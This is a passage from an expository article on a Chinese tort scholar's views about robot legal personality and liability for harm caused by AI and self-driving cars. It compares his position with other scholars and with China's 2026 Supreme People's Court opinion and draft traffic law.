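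Dou Haiyang (2023), in *《民法典》侵权责任编体系化的成就与完善方向* ("The systematization of the Civil Code's tort book"), finds the same tendency throughout the tort book, arguing that the legislators protected people's freedom to act and relied less on rules designed mainly to help victims. Zhang Gu (2009) had already argued for this balance in his comments on the earlier bill, *作为救济法的侵权法，也是自由保障法* ("Tort law provides relief and also protects liberty"). Yang's list of three grounds had given judges a general power to share losses in the name of fairness, but under the Civil Code they may do so only in cases the legislature has set in advance.

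## How he came to write on robots, self-driving cars and AI

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, published a plan for developing AI, in which it called for the law to define AI's "legal subjects" and their rights, duties and liabilities. The Chinese phrase could mean that AI should become a legal subject, or only that lawmakers should say which people and companies answer for it. The Civil Code was still unfinished, so civil lawyers with views on this had good reason to publish their views quickly.

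The Shanghai journal 东方法学 alone printed at least five articles on AI in its third issue of 2018. One was *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law in the age of AI") by Wang Liming (2018), Yang's old co-author and opponent. Wang urged the drafters of the code to deal with AI's effects on privacy, data, copyright and accidents.

Yang's article, 人工类人格 ("Artificial quasi-personality"), came out the same year in another journal, 求是学刊. According to its subtitle, it covers both the status of intelligent robots in civil law and liability for the harm they do. The plan and the unfinished code probably explain the timing.

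### A robot with a will but no body

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties. People have it from birth, and companies get it when they register. A robot with legal personality could own money, sign a contract and be taken to court, whereas a robot without it is someone's property.

Shi Guanbin, a law professor at Hainan University, summarized Yang's argument in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On AI as a civil-law subject", 2019). Yang compared robots with people in body, mind and social role. He was willing to suppose that a robot has some consciousness, a will of its own and even an independent place in society. But he held that legal personality requires a human body and a human brain, which robots lack. He therefore concluded that a robot remains an object in law, and he called this position "artificial quasi-personality".

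Yang's term 类人格 is easy to misread because "quasi-personality" is also a translation of 准人格, which some Chinese supporters of robot personhood use to mean a real legal person with fewer rights than a human being. 类人格 means something closer to "person-like", and Yang still classes robots as things.

Yang conceded more than most opponents of robot personhood did. Wang Liming argued that a robot's algorithms determine what it does and that it cannot yet think for itself. Wang accepted that this might change and that robots might then qualify as persons. Yang's argument rests on robots' lack of a human body, which better software will not give them, so it does not depend on how intelligent they become.

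Shi pointed out that the law treats companies as persons even though they have neither bodies nor brains. This is a serious problem for Yang's requirement of a body if he meant it to cover every kind of legal person. His test works better for newborn babies, who are persons in law from birth even though they cannot reason or make a contract. Their status is hard to explain if legal personality depends on intelligence.

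If a robot is a thing, it has no money, and the victim has to claim from a human being or a company. Wang described an accident at a trade fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, when a robot called Xiao Pang ("Little Fatty") malfunctioned, smashed the glass of a stand without any command and injured one person. The injured person could claim from the manufacturer if the robot was defective, or from the exhibitor if its staff had been careless. Wang warned that several firms may have written a robot's program together, so the victim may struggle to work out which firm to claim from. Making the robot a person in law would not solve this, because someone would still have to give it the money to pay.

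### Electronic persons

Guo Shaofei (2018), an associate professor at Henan Normal University, wanted to go much further than Yang. In *"电子人"法律主体论* ("The 'electronic person' as a legal subject"), he took the State Council's phrase as a reason to give AI its own legal status. His electronic person is a machine or computer system with human-like intelligence and some autonomy. A cash machine would not qualify, because it only follows fixed steps.

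Guo thought governments were already moving in this direction. In 2010 Japan entered Paro, a furry robot seal that keeps old people company, in a family register with its inventor as the father. In 2016 the American road safety agency told Google that the company's self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be responsible for repairing the damage they cause. That October, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot.

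These examples are weaker than they look. Google had asked how vehicle safety standards applied to its cars, which has little to do with whether a car can own property or owe damages. The European Parliament only wanted lawmakers to examine the idea. According to Shi, Sophia's developers had planned its apparently intelligent answers in advance. Guo admitted that such cases were few and some were only proposals.

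His argument from everyday use was better. Suppose a care robot notices that an old man is running out of household supplies and orders expensive replacements. If the robot is a thing, the man must pay for them all. If it is an electronic person acting as his agent, the rules on agents apply, and Guo expected people to trust such robots more. But the legislature could protect the man more simply, for example by letting him cancel orders a machine placed for him.

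Shi thought robot personhood was possible but not urgent, and sketched how it might work. Each robot would carry compulsory liability insurance, much as a new company starts with capital. The owner would hold the robot's earnings, which victims could claim once the insurance ran out. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If no insurer agreed, the robot would have to stop work, and an owner who kept using it would share liability for everything it did.

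Suppose a delivery robot with 300,000 yuan of insurance and 50,000 yuan in earnings causes an injury that costs 400,000 yuan. If the robot alone is liable, the victim is 50,000 yuan short, but if the robot is a defective product, the victim can claim the whole sum from the manufacturer. Personhood could therefore protect the companies behind a robot at the victim's expense, which is a practical reason to prefer Yang's position even for someone who doubts his point about bodies.

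Shi did not think the law needed the scheme yet, because courts could treat a robot's writing as the work of the human who used it, and product liability or insurance could cover accidents with self-driving cars. He had apparently found nobody who wanted to deal with those accidents by making the car a legal person.

Feng Jie (2019), a lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, rejected robot personhood altogether in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A jurisprudential reflection on the legal status of AI agents"). Feng argued that a legal person must be able to understand rights and duties, and that the law must also have a good reason to grant them. A chimpanzee beaten for stealing a banana learns that stealing has bad results, but not that it is wrong. Feng thought the same would be true of even a robot able to work out its own rules, which could connect an action with a penalty but could not grasp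 that it ought to obey.

This part of the argument is open to doubt. Feng assumed that a machine can only learn what follows from what, which is close to the point in dispute. It is also hard to say how a robot could show that it understood a duty rather than merely avoiding a penalty.

Feng's answer about companies is stronger, and Yang could use it too. A human being with a body and a brain signs a company's contracts, and the law treats the signing as the company's act. The company's property also ultimately belongs to people. A robot that acts by itself has no such people acting for it. On this view, companies are not an exception to Yang's rule, because people with bodies always act for them.

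Feng also dismissed every status halfway between person and thing. He reasoned that an entity either can hold rights or cannot, and that how many it holds is a separate matter. Feng did not mention Yang, and the criticism does not apply to Yang if his robot is simply an object. But it does raise the question of what Yang's new term adds, since a court could reach the same result without it if the robot is property and its manufacturer pays under the ordinary rules.

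### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

Yang wrote about self-driving cars in a 2025 article, *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究* ("A comparative study of local rules on liability for accidents with self-driving cars"). The journal, 法学杂志, lists the author at Guangdong University of Finance and Economics rather than Renmin, but he is very probably the same man, because the Renmin professor was due to give a talk with almost the same title later that year.

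China had no national rules on who pays for these accidents, so some local legislatures had written their own. Yang found that most had adopted only general provisions, but a few had gone into enough detail to be useful to the national legislature. The local rules depended on whether the self-driving system was active, which Yang thought was a practical way to divide the cases. If the system is off, he wrote, "human responsibility" applies, meaning the ordinary rules for traffic accidents. If it is on, "vehicle responsibility" applies, by which he meant product liability. He had already edited a comparative book on product liability, but he thought its rules needed additions to work properly for self-driving cars.

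Suppose a self-driving car hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing through no fault of her own, and the insurers' payments fall 200,000 yuan short of her losses. If a human was driving with the system off, her case is fairly easy, because Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law requires the vehicle's side to compensate pedestrians who were not at fault.

If the system was on, under Yang's rule she would claim against the manufacturer or the seller. Like the parents in the milk powder case, she would have to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. Perhaps the car's cameras failed to detect her against a low sun. The manufacturer may reply that no camera is perfect and that a human driver would have missed her too. The manufacturer also has the records of what the system detected, and she does not. Without additions to the product rules, she could find it harder to get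 compensation after being hit by a self-driving car than after being hit by a careless human driver.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, Yang's former employer, the Supreme People's Court, published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinion on the lawful trial of disputes involving AI"), which has 24 articles to guide judges in AI cases. China still had no general AI statute, so the court worked from existing laws. Article 3 makes fault the default basis for liability. No-fault liability and presumed fault apply only where a law clearly provides for them.

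When deciding fault, judges should consider the AI's autonomy, transparency and potential for harm, and what its developer or provider could have done to prevent the harm. They should also consider whether the user could foresee and control the result. The AI's autonomy therefore helps to show what its developers and users should have done. The court names developers and users, not the AI, as the parties who may be liable. In practice, this is consistent with the position of Yang, Wang and Feng, and with Shi's view that existing law was enough for now.

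Article 3 also fits Yang's general theory of tort, but the Civil Code already makes fault the basic rule, so the court did not need his theory to reach the same result.

AI in physical form, such as a self-driving car, comes under product liability. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explained in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules") why generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, is treated differently. It mainly outputs information and does not injure anyone directly, so its providers are liable only if they were at fault. Medical uses call for more care, but liability still depends on fault.

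This division can look arbitrary. If a robot nurse injects ten times the right dose because of a defect, the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But if a patient takes the same dose on a chatbot's recommendation and suffers the same injury, the patient must prove that the provider was at fault. One possible defence of the division is that the patient could have checked the chatbot's advice, but many patients would not know how.

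The court's approach to the woman on the crossing differs from Yang's. An Ranran (2026) described it in *读懂最高法新规* ("Understanding the Supreme People's Court's new rules"), drawing on a commentary by the head of the court's research office and colleagues. Judges first apply the ordinary traffic rules to decide what each side owes. They then look at the cause of the accident to decide who on the car's side should ultimately bear the loss. If a defect caused the accident, the woman may also claim from the manufacturer or the seller.

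Yang first asks whether the system was on, while the court starts with traffic liability whether it was on or not. Starting with traffic liability is better for the woman, because she can claim from the car's side without first proving a defect. Yang and the court agree that existing law can handle the accident and that product liability is the way to claim against the manufacturer.

The court's approach also leaves it unclear who on the car's side should pay when a car was driving itself and had no defect. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that a self-driving car has no driver in the usual sense. He thought the people inside might still have some duty to supervise it, but would leave that question until there were more such cars on the road.

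Most cars with these features still need a human driver. In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang used an illegal device to stop his car's assisted-driving system from detecting that he was not paying attention. He slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a 4,000-yuan fine, and the Supreme People's Court later made the case a guide for other judges. It held that the driver remains responsible for driving even when an assistance system is active.

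But the manufacturer may also have to pay. Suppose the woman was injured because an assisted-driving system braked too late while the driver was looking at a phone. She can sue both the driver and the manufacturer under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which divides the damages between people whose separate wrongs caused the same harm. If the court finds the driver 60 per cent responsible, the driver owes her 120,000 yuan and the manufacturer owes her 80,000. If it cannot work out the shares, each owes 100,000.

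The commentary presents this as a help to victims whose driver cannot pay, and it does help them, but only partly. If the driver in the 60 per cent case has no money, the woman still gets only 80,000 yuan, because the manufacturer does not have to cover the driver's share.

Yang's division between on and off also needs a rule about timing. Liu Xi (2026) reported, in *"临危甩锅"成历史！* ("Passing the buck at the last moment is history!"), that some assisted-driving systems had switched off about a second before a crash and left the driver in charge. If a self-driving system did the same, and the law considered only whether it was on at impact, the manufacturer could turn vehicle responsibility into human responsibility just as an accident became unavoidable. The court's questions about defects and causes avoid this problem, since switching off too late may itself be a defect.

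The court also addressed the woman's difficulty in getting evidence. Judges can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records. Sun explained that if a company that controls electronic data refuses without good reason, the judge may presume that the other side's claim is true. That would make Yang's product-liability approach much more useful to her.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the legislature began considering on 25 August 2026, is closer to how Yang divides the cases. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible if a car breaks a traffic rule while its self-driving system is on. If the system is off, the car counts as an ordinary one. Liu described this as a rule about traffic offences, so it does not by itself decide who compensates a pedestrian.

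None of this shows that Yang influenced the new rules. Local legislatures divided cases by whether the system was on before he wrote about them. People's Court Daily (2026) reported in *技术不是"免责牌"* ("Technology is no excuse") that a group began drafting the court's opinion in 2025 and consulted local courts, industry, government departments and scholars, but it did not name the scholars.

Yang's latest known work on the subject is the talk planned for Macau on 26 October 2025. The University of Macau's tentative programme gave him fifteen minutes and the closing remarks. Wang Zhu and Dong Chunhua, who translated his English book, were scheduled to speak on product liability in the digital age and on the grounds of liability for harm by AI. Dou Haiyang planned to explain why liability for AI products differs from product liability, Yang's own starting point.
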